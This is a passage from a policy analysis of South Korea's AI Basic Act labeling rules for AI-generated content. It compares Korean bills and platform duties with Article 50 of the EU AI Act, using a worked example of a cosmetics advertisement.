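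China's experience would also be hard to transfer directly. Its platforms already screen posts extensively for the state and verify users' identities, so checking for AI labels adds less work there than it would for a Korean forum with a few employees. Korea could more easily borrow the shared label format. A legal duty to read labels would have little effect if every generator wrote them differently. A Chinese national standard specifies how to write the hidden label, so platforms know what to look for. International platforms, by contrast, missed most of the Kling AI files in the September upload test, although the files carried metadata.

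### Why platforms, and what they would have to do

The best reason to bind platforms is that they control what viewers see, including whether a hidden label survives the upload and becomes a visible notice. A duty on platforms would also help affected persons, whom Article 31 leaves out. And a regulator can supervise a few large platforms more easily than the millions of people who post on them.

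The strength of the objections depends on what the law requires. "Maintain and manage" could mean only that a platform must not delete a label already attached to a file. It could also mean showing viewers a notice when a file contains a hidden label, or searching every upload for unlabeled AI content.

#### Cost and false positives

Keeping existing metadata is fairly cheap, since the platform mainly has to change how it compresses and stores files. A messaging service could do this without examining what people send. Showing a notice requires the platform to read several formats and redesign its pages. Detecting unlabeled content costs the most, because the platform has to run detection software on everything and pay people to handle complaints.

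The duty to display labels would burden small platforms more than Naver or Google. Digital Watch's *AI-generated ads face new disclosure rules in South Korea* mentions concerns about innovation and uneven compliance burdens, but it doesn't estimate the cost. The Assembly could limit the display duty to large platforms and require small ones only not to remove or alter labels.

Detection would also produce many wrong labels. Suppose people upload a million pictures to a platform, 50,000 of them AI-made and unlabeled. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would correctly label 45,000 pictures and mislabel 19,000 human-made ones, so about 30% of its labels would be wrong. A photographer whose work is marked as AI could lose a sale or be accused of faking a news picture.

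China's "suspected" label reflects this uncertainty better, but it still casts doubt on the photographer, who would need a way to appeal. *Regulating Individual Posts Has Its Limits* (Kim Min-a, 2026) reports that speakers in a wider Korean debate on platform regulation have already asked for appeals against wrongful removals and account suspensions. The same procedure could cover wrongful AI labels.

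#### Effects on speech

Korea recently had a bitter argument over platform duties. On December 24, 2025, the Assembly passed a separate Network Act amendment against illegal and false information by 170 votes to 3, with many opposition lawmakers boycotting the vote. DW's *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy* (2026) reports that the US government, a UN agency and media organizations criticized it. The amendment took effect on July 7, 2026, and gives large platforms new self-regulatory duties, according to Shin & Kim. *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules* (Jung, 2026) reports that it also allows punitive damages against YouTubers with more than 100,000 subscribers who display unlawful content.

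CCIA's *Proposed Amendments to Korea's Network Act to Control Content* (2025) objected that the amendments would make companies police "false or manipulated information", a vaguely defined category. That objection applies less to AI labels, because whether AI made a video is a narrower question than whether its message is false, and a labeled post stays online.

It applies more to the emergency measures in Cho's bill, which could affect a post before the review committee has looked at it. When a fake doctor is selling dangerous pills, waiting for the review may do more harm than blocking a post by mistake. The same power would be harder to defend if it were used on a satirical video of a politician, so it is important that the bill limits the measures to serious harm to life or property.

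A labeling duty for everyone who posts could also discourage lawful speech if the penalties were high. Digital Today mentions no exception for art or for a holiday photo from which AI removed a stranger. Without such exceptions, ordinary people would face the same questions about borderline cases that companies have been asking the Ministry's help desk for a year.

#### Foreign platforms

Korea has so far enforced the July amendment's platform duties poorly. Two months after the amendment took effect, only one of the nine large platforms designated by the regulator, the online forum DC Inside, had submitted its policies and operating data on false information. Kim Jong-cheol, the regulator's chair, told lawmakers that he had no adequate means to compel the others (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *Science Committee Examines Platforms, Tving and AI*). He wants stronger legislation. To enforce a duty to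 preserve AI labels, the regulator would need at least the power to demand data, or it could not tell whether anyone was complying.

Korean companies fear that they will follow the rules while foreign competitors do not. In the first decisions under the July amendment, the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body, asked its members to delete or block three items. One used a fake AI-made newspaper to distort the history of the 1980 May 18 uprising in Gwangju. *KISO Acts on False and Manipulated Information* (Byun Sang-geun, 2026) reports that YouTube makes its own decisions under its own policies, which has prompted complaints of reverse discrimination. The National Assembly's research service thinks a private body cannot keep judging such cases one by one and recommends a separate law.

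Google and Meta earn money from Korean advertising, so the Korean government has some leverage over them. It has much less over a service like Telegram, which has no servers in Korea. The U.S. government's criticism of the July amendment suggests that strict penalties on American platforms could also cause a trade dispute. In such a dispute, Korea would find it easier to defend a narrow duty to preserve labels and display those that platforms can already read than an order to find every unlabeled AI video.

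Lawmakers are also discussing even broader platform duties. At a December 4, 2026 debate on a possible Digital Safety Act, participants argued that platforms should have to build safety into their services from the design stage, according to *"Addictive Design Must Be Stopped"* (Park Seo-rin, 2026). That proposal addresses harm to users in general, so it could overlap with the labeling bills without settling who has to keep an AI label on a video.

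## Proposals to rewrite the duty, compared with EU rules

The platform bills would leave Article 31 as it is. During 2026 the government and several lawmakers also worked on changing the article itself.

### Item 34 of the AI Action Plan

The presidential council on AI made the first proposal in Item 34 of its national AI Action Plan, telling the Ministry to change whom the Act protects and to improve the Act's transparency rules. Park presents this instruction as a response to the Ministry's decision to narrow the Act through interpretation. In his view, that decision made developers responsible for protecting sophisticated businesses, which often control how the AI is used.

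The Assembly would probably need to change both whom Article 31 protects and whom it binds. If it only replaced "users" with "users and affected persons", the company providing the AI generator would have to design its labels with viewers in mind, but its customer could still crop them out. If it only added advertisers to the companies that must label, an advertiser might not have to notify anyone, because people who watch an advertisement have not received an AI product and so are not "users".

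On November 6, 2026, the council also decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to Kim Dong-won's *Amend Existing Laws First for AI Legislation* (2026). Defense and security, which the Act doesn't cover, will instead get a separate law. This principle favors rewriting Article 31 but fits poorly with the media regulator's plan for a new user protection law.

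### Kim Woo-young's bill on editing and creative works

On July 8, 2026, Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 colleagues proposed relaxing the labeling duty. According to Park Su-hyeong's *Labeling Duty for Generative AI to Be Partly Eased* (2026), operators would not have to label output if the AI:

- only assisted with standard editing; or
- did not substantially change the data the user supplied, or its meaning.

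The bill is meant to remove the labeling requirement for edits such as generating a background, correcting colors and tidying up a picture. Kim said that AI output needs transparency, but that requiring labels for simple touch-ups doesn't fit how creators and companies work.

The two conditions closely follow an exception in Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, but the EU exception applies only to the machine-readable mark. A company that publishes a deepfake must still disclose it, even if the tool that made it was exempt from marking it. Park Su-hyeong describes Kim's exemption as applying to "the labeling duty" without limiting it to ordinary output. If the exemption also covers Article 31(3), a service could release some realistic edited pictures without any label.

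A shop might use background generation to replace the messy kitchen behind a teapot with a plain wall, which misleads nobody about the teapot. The same function could place a politician photographed at home in front of a burning building. That changes the picture's meaning, so it fails the second condition. But an operator has to meet only one of the two conditions, and could argue that replacing a background is standard editing. Lawmakers could close this gap by limiting the exemption to Article 31(2), as the EU in effect does.

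The second condition would settle some of companies' questions about minor corrections. If a language model fixes three commas in a customer's letter, the meaning doesn't change, so the letter would need no label. The condition would not settle whether an AI draft needs a label after a person heavily rewrites it, because the bill's test is how much the AI changed the user's material.

Kim's bill also replaces "artistic or creative works" in Article 31(3) with "cultural products", as defined in Korea's law on promoting cultural industries. Operators could label these products no more intrusively than necessary. A company whose app generates short dramas could more easily show that they qualify. But the cultural industries law mainly covers commercial products, so an amateur's satirical video might qualify less easily than it does now. Lawmakers would also need to stop advertisers from calling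 realistic advertisements cultural products to get a discreet label.

The government could exempt light editing without the Assembly, because Article 31(4) lets it set exceptions in the Enforcement Decree. Only the Assembly can replace the definition of creative works, because that definition is in the Act.

Kim's bill was one of nine that lawmakers introduced between June 22 and August 3 to amend the Act, An Se-jun reports. Most concern other matters, such as AI agents, training data and the use of AI to manage workers. By August 7, seven were with the science and ICT committee, and the other two were still open for public comment.

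### Ahn Cheol-soo's bill to divide the duty

In late July, Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party introduced a bill that would give the two types of operator different labeling duties. AI developers would add machine-readable labels to output, and companies that build services on their models would add labels that users can recognize. A committee was still reviewing the proposal in late September, according to Cho Byeo-ri. There is no sign that the Assembly had passed either Ahn's bill or Kim's by early December.

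For realistic video, Ahn's division would improve on the current rules because the developer's hidden mark might remain even if someone cropped out the logo.

The bill could be stricter than the present law for ordinary output. The company that made the cartoon fox can currently let customers download it with a hidden mark and a message in the download window. If service companies always had to use a label that users can recognize, the fox might need a logo. The Decree could avoid this by explicitly accepting the message as the service company's label.

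The bill also depends on developers having marked the output properly. A start-up may build its app on an open-weight model that came without a watermark, or its own software may destroy the mark when it resizes a picture. Park Dong-hae reports that the Federation of Korean Industries has raised a related problem with high-impact AI, where service companies need information from developers but the law only requires developers to make an effort to supply it. The federation wants to make supplying it compulsory. Labels would need a similar rule because, without a detector from the developer, a service company can't check whether an invisible watermark has survived.

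### The Ministry's study group

The Ministry has been preparing its own amendment. At the end of March 2026, it set up a 50-person study group with subgroups for academic and legal questions, industry, and civil society. Each subgroup debates the issues, and the full group then tries to reconcile their views (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *AI Basic Act Study Group Begins Drafting*). The group had met 49 times by mid-November.

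In September, a drafting team began turning the group's conclusions into legal text. The team includes the subgroup leaders because the organizers thought written minutes would not convey everything members had meant. It is also considering the bills before the Assembly and newer subjects such as AI agents and robots.

An official at the National Information Society Agency, which supports the team, told Lee Na-yeon that the team might write two or more versions of the most disputed articles. Article 31 is an obvious candidate. One version could keep the duty on companies that supply AI, as industry would probably prefer, while another could extend it to organizations that publish AI content. Offering both would show lawmakers where the disagreement is, but would also mean that eight months of meetings had not resolved it.

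The Ministry planned to discuss the proposals at a public hearing in December. Hong Ji-hu, who reported the plan on November 16, says the main change concerns whom the Act binds, but does not give the hearing date or any draft wording. The Ministry considers AI agents too unsettled for legislation and intends to start with a safety guideline. Kim Dong-won's *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (2026) reports that Kang Ji-won of BKL told a seminar on November 16 that it is still unclear who should bear which duties under the Act.

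### What Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires

The EU already divides its labeling duties, but differently from how Ahn proposes. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 describe two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, meaning it decides whether and how to use the system. The same company can be both a provider and a deployer.

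In the EU, a start-up that sells a video app under its own name is normally a provider, even if another company trained the app's model. The deployer is more often the business that uses the app to make something, and the Korean Act treats that business as a user. A Korean reader could easily misread "deployer" as a company that builds a service on someone else's model. Article 50 does not directly bind the developers of general-purpose models, but the Commission encourages them to build in marks that app companies can rely on.

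#### Duties of providers

Under the EU rules, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also give synthetic text, sound, images and video a detectable, machine-readable mark, using a method that is "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". Korea's Decree sets no such standard. In Korea, the author field can be enough for ordinary output, but it would be unlikely to count as robust under the EU standard.

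A provider doesn't have to mark output if its system only assists with standard editing, or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Certain systems that the law authorizes for use against crime are also exempt.

#### Duties of deployers

Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The disclosure must be clear, appear no later than the viewer's first exposure, and meet accessibility rules. The rules are lighter for artistic, satirical and fictional works.

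Unlike Korea, the EU requires a hidden mark on most synthetic content and a visible disclosure on a much smaller part of it. Meeting one requirement doesn't satisfy the other. Kim Mi-jeong quotes Jeong Won-jun of Lee & Ko, who regards this combination as the main difference between the two systems.

Under EU law, people who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, even if they post a deepfake on social media. But the Commission treats any activity that regularly earns money as professional. A YouTuber with steady advertising income would therefore have to disclose her realistic AI videos in the EU, while in Korea her income makes no difference.

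#### What applies now

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Begins in Earnest* (Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyeok-woo, 2026) reports that providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. That extension is over, so all the Article 50 duties now apply. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules doesn't affect the labeling duties.

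Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that don't sign it have to prove that their own marking and labeling methods are equally adequate, according to the European Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

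### One advertisement under both systems

Suppose the staff of a Seoul cosmetics company make a 30-second video of a famous singer walking through its new shop. The singer agrees to the use of her likeness but never visits. The staff use a Korean start-up's generator, which runs on an American developer's model, and post the video on a social platform for customers in Korea and France. The singer doesn't recommend any product, so the Fair Trade Commission's rules on endorsements don't apply.

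| Party | Korea now | Korea under Ahn's bill | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model developer | An operator, but its share of the duty is unclear | Adds a machine-readable mark | Encouraged to add a mark |
| Korean start-up | Gives advance notice and puts a visible label on the whole video | Gives advance notice and adds a label users can recognize | Adds a detectable machine-readable mark |
| Cosmetics company | No duty | No duty | Discloses the deepfake to viewers |
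| Social platform | No duty | No duty | No duty under Article 50, but encouraged to preserve marks |
| Fan who reposts the video for fun | No duty | No duty | No duty |

In Korea, the start-up delivers the video with a logo in the corner. The cosmetics company can crop out the logo before posting the video without anyone breaking the AI Basic Act. Under Ahn's bill, a hidden mark would remain in the file, but French and Korean viewers would see a notice only if the platform read the mark and displayed one.

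Under EU law, the start-up could deliver the video with no visible logo. The cosmetics company would then have to tell viewers that AI made the video, even though the company is in Seoul. The Commission's guidelines give almost the same example, in which a foreign company counts as a deployer because its advertisement shows a celebrity deepfake in the EU.

The start-up's position in Europe is less certain. EU law can reach foreign providers when people in the EU use their system's output. The guidelines add that if a provider doesn't offer its system in the EU, use that it could not foresee or did not authorize should not be enough on its own to bring it under the law. A start-up that sells only to Korean shops has a good argument that it is not covered, but one that advertises its generator to exporters does not.

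If the cosmetics company had ordered an advertisement from an agency and left the agency to decide whether to use AI, the agency would be the deployer. The two companies would benefit from agreeing in their contract on who adds the disclosure. The Commission also expects deployers to use contracts and display settings to keep the label visible when other companies distribute the video.

Neither system does much about a dishonest advertiser, since a fraudster who would crop out the Korean logo would also ignore the EU's disclosure duty. But EU authorities, unlike Korean ones, could punish him for the missing disclosure if they found him.

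### The case for moving toward the EU division

The best argument for the EU division is that it makes the company showing a deepfake to the public disclose it. The cosmetics company chose to use AI, knows where the video will appear and controls what viewers see. The start-up knows none of this when it exports the file. Putting the duty on the publisher would answer Park's complaint that Article 31 requires notice to customers who already know, and it would end the odd result that a company may lawfully delete a label the law required its supplier to add.

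Dividing the duties could also be fairer to service companies. *Outline of AI User Protection Act Emerges* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) reports that Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association warned at a November 30 debate on the planned user protection law that service companies could become liable for technical features they can't change. An app that can't add its own text watermark is a good example, although she was not talking about watermarks in particular. On this point, Ahn's bill would help the app's company more than EU law, which makes the company responsible for the mark as a provider.

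Jeong Won-jun proposes dividing the duty among providers, service companies and platforms. Providers would add machine-readable marks and supply detectors and technical documents, service companies would inform people when they first see the content, and platforms would preserve existing marks. He warns that if Korean rules differ too much from international systems for tracing content, Korean companies will have to develop and maintain two sets of labels. A lighter rule in Korea would then save exporters little.

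His warning applies mainly to companies that sell abroad. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University who heads Korea's AI law association, told Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyeok-woo that he expected little immediate effect on Korean companies, because they had been considering the same issues for some time. He thought the government might still borrow the EU's detailed criteria when it revises the deepfake rules.

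Korea could adopt part of the EU model without changing who the rules bind. Because the Decree sets the labeling methods, the government could require operators to add both the logo and a robust hidden mark to realistic video. That would fix a weakness in the present rules without adding a duty for cafés or freelance designers.

### The case against

The main burden of the EU's division of duties would fall on the ordinary businesses that the Ministry chose to exclude. A bakery, unlike a large company, probably can't ask a lawyer whether a picture needs a disclosure.

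Enforcement would also become harder. If 20,000 businesses use one generator, the Ministry can currently check the logo by testing that one service. It would have to supervise 20,001 companies if each business also had to disclose its deepfakes.

The burden depends heavily on how Korea defines a deepfake. The EU's definition covers content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The furniture shop's photorealistic picture of an invented living room clearly meets Korea's wider definition, but it is less clear whether it meets the EU's. If the Assembly copied the EU's duty on deployers but kept the wider Korean definition, it could burden small businesses more than the EU does.

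Lawmakers could limit the damage by exempting small businesses or by applying the duty only to those whose content carries a real risk of deception. Jeong suggests strict standards for deepfakes, impersonation in advertisements, elections, disasters and health, and lighter ones for spelling corrections, routine editing and internal use. He also wants the government to give smaller companies shared labeling tools, testing facilities and model contracts.

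Korea has started doing this outside the AI Basic Act. The election law applies to anyone who campaigns with a deepfake, and the Fair Trade Commission's guidelines apply to advertisers that use virtual people in endorsements. Extending such rules one field at a time would leave some cases uncovered, such as the singer's visit to the shop, but it would avoid burdening the bakery.

Park objects more broadly to rules that apply across every sector. He argues that harm from AI is usually tied to the older risks of each field, so a general AI law tends to duplicate existing rules. The EU had a reason to accept that duplication because it wanted one set of rules for a market of many countries, but Korea has no such market to unify.

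Korea also has very little EU experience to draw on. The EU's duties are four months old, and its marking rule has applied to older systems only since December 2. Nobody yet knows whether small deployers will comply, or whether viewers will see more labels as a result. If Korea waited a year, it could learn from the EU's mistakes, but its companies would spend that year under rules that the Ministry already plans to change.

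### Park's alternative

Park agrees with the EU that even a simplified law should distinguish between developers, distributors and businesses that use AI. But he would drop Korea's compulsory visible watermarks and rely on invisible ones, which developers would add and platforms would detect under self-regulation.

This fits his other recommendations. He thinks a law should clearly define its duties and the companies it binds, and stay flexible by adopting international industry standards. He would also separate rules for AI systems from rules for the products and services built on them. The system rules would cover invisible watermarks, since the developer adds them to everything the system makes. The product and service rules would cover visible notices, and the law for each field could decide whether a political advertisement or a film needs one.

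The plan would suit small businesses. The cosmetics company would have no general duty to disclose, the start-up could export videos without a logo, and developers could use one watermark for Korea and Europe. Customers would no longer have to choose between keeping an ugly logo and cropping it out.

It is weak because it relies on voluntary action by developers and platforms. A developer could leave out the watermark to save money, and a platform could ignore it, as platforms often did in the September upload test. Until platforms do much better, dropping the logo would leave many viewers of realistic videos with no notice.

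The EU's code of practice suggests a way to use industry standards without making the duty voluntary. EU law requires a mark, and companies can prove they comply by following the code or by showing that their own method works equally well. Jeong recommends that Korea similarly presume that companies comply if they follow a standard or code recognized by the government. A start-up could then install an approved watermark and know that it was presumed to comply, and the Ministry could update the list of approved methods as the technology improved. The logo on realistic video could stay until tests showed that platforms reliably turn hidden marks into notices that people see.
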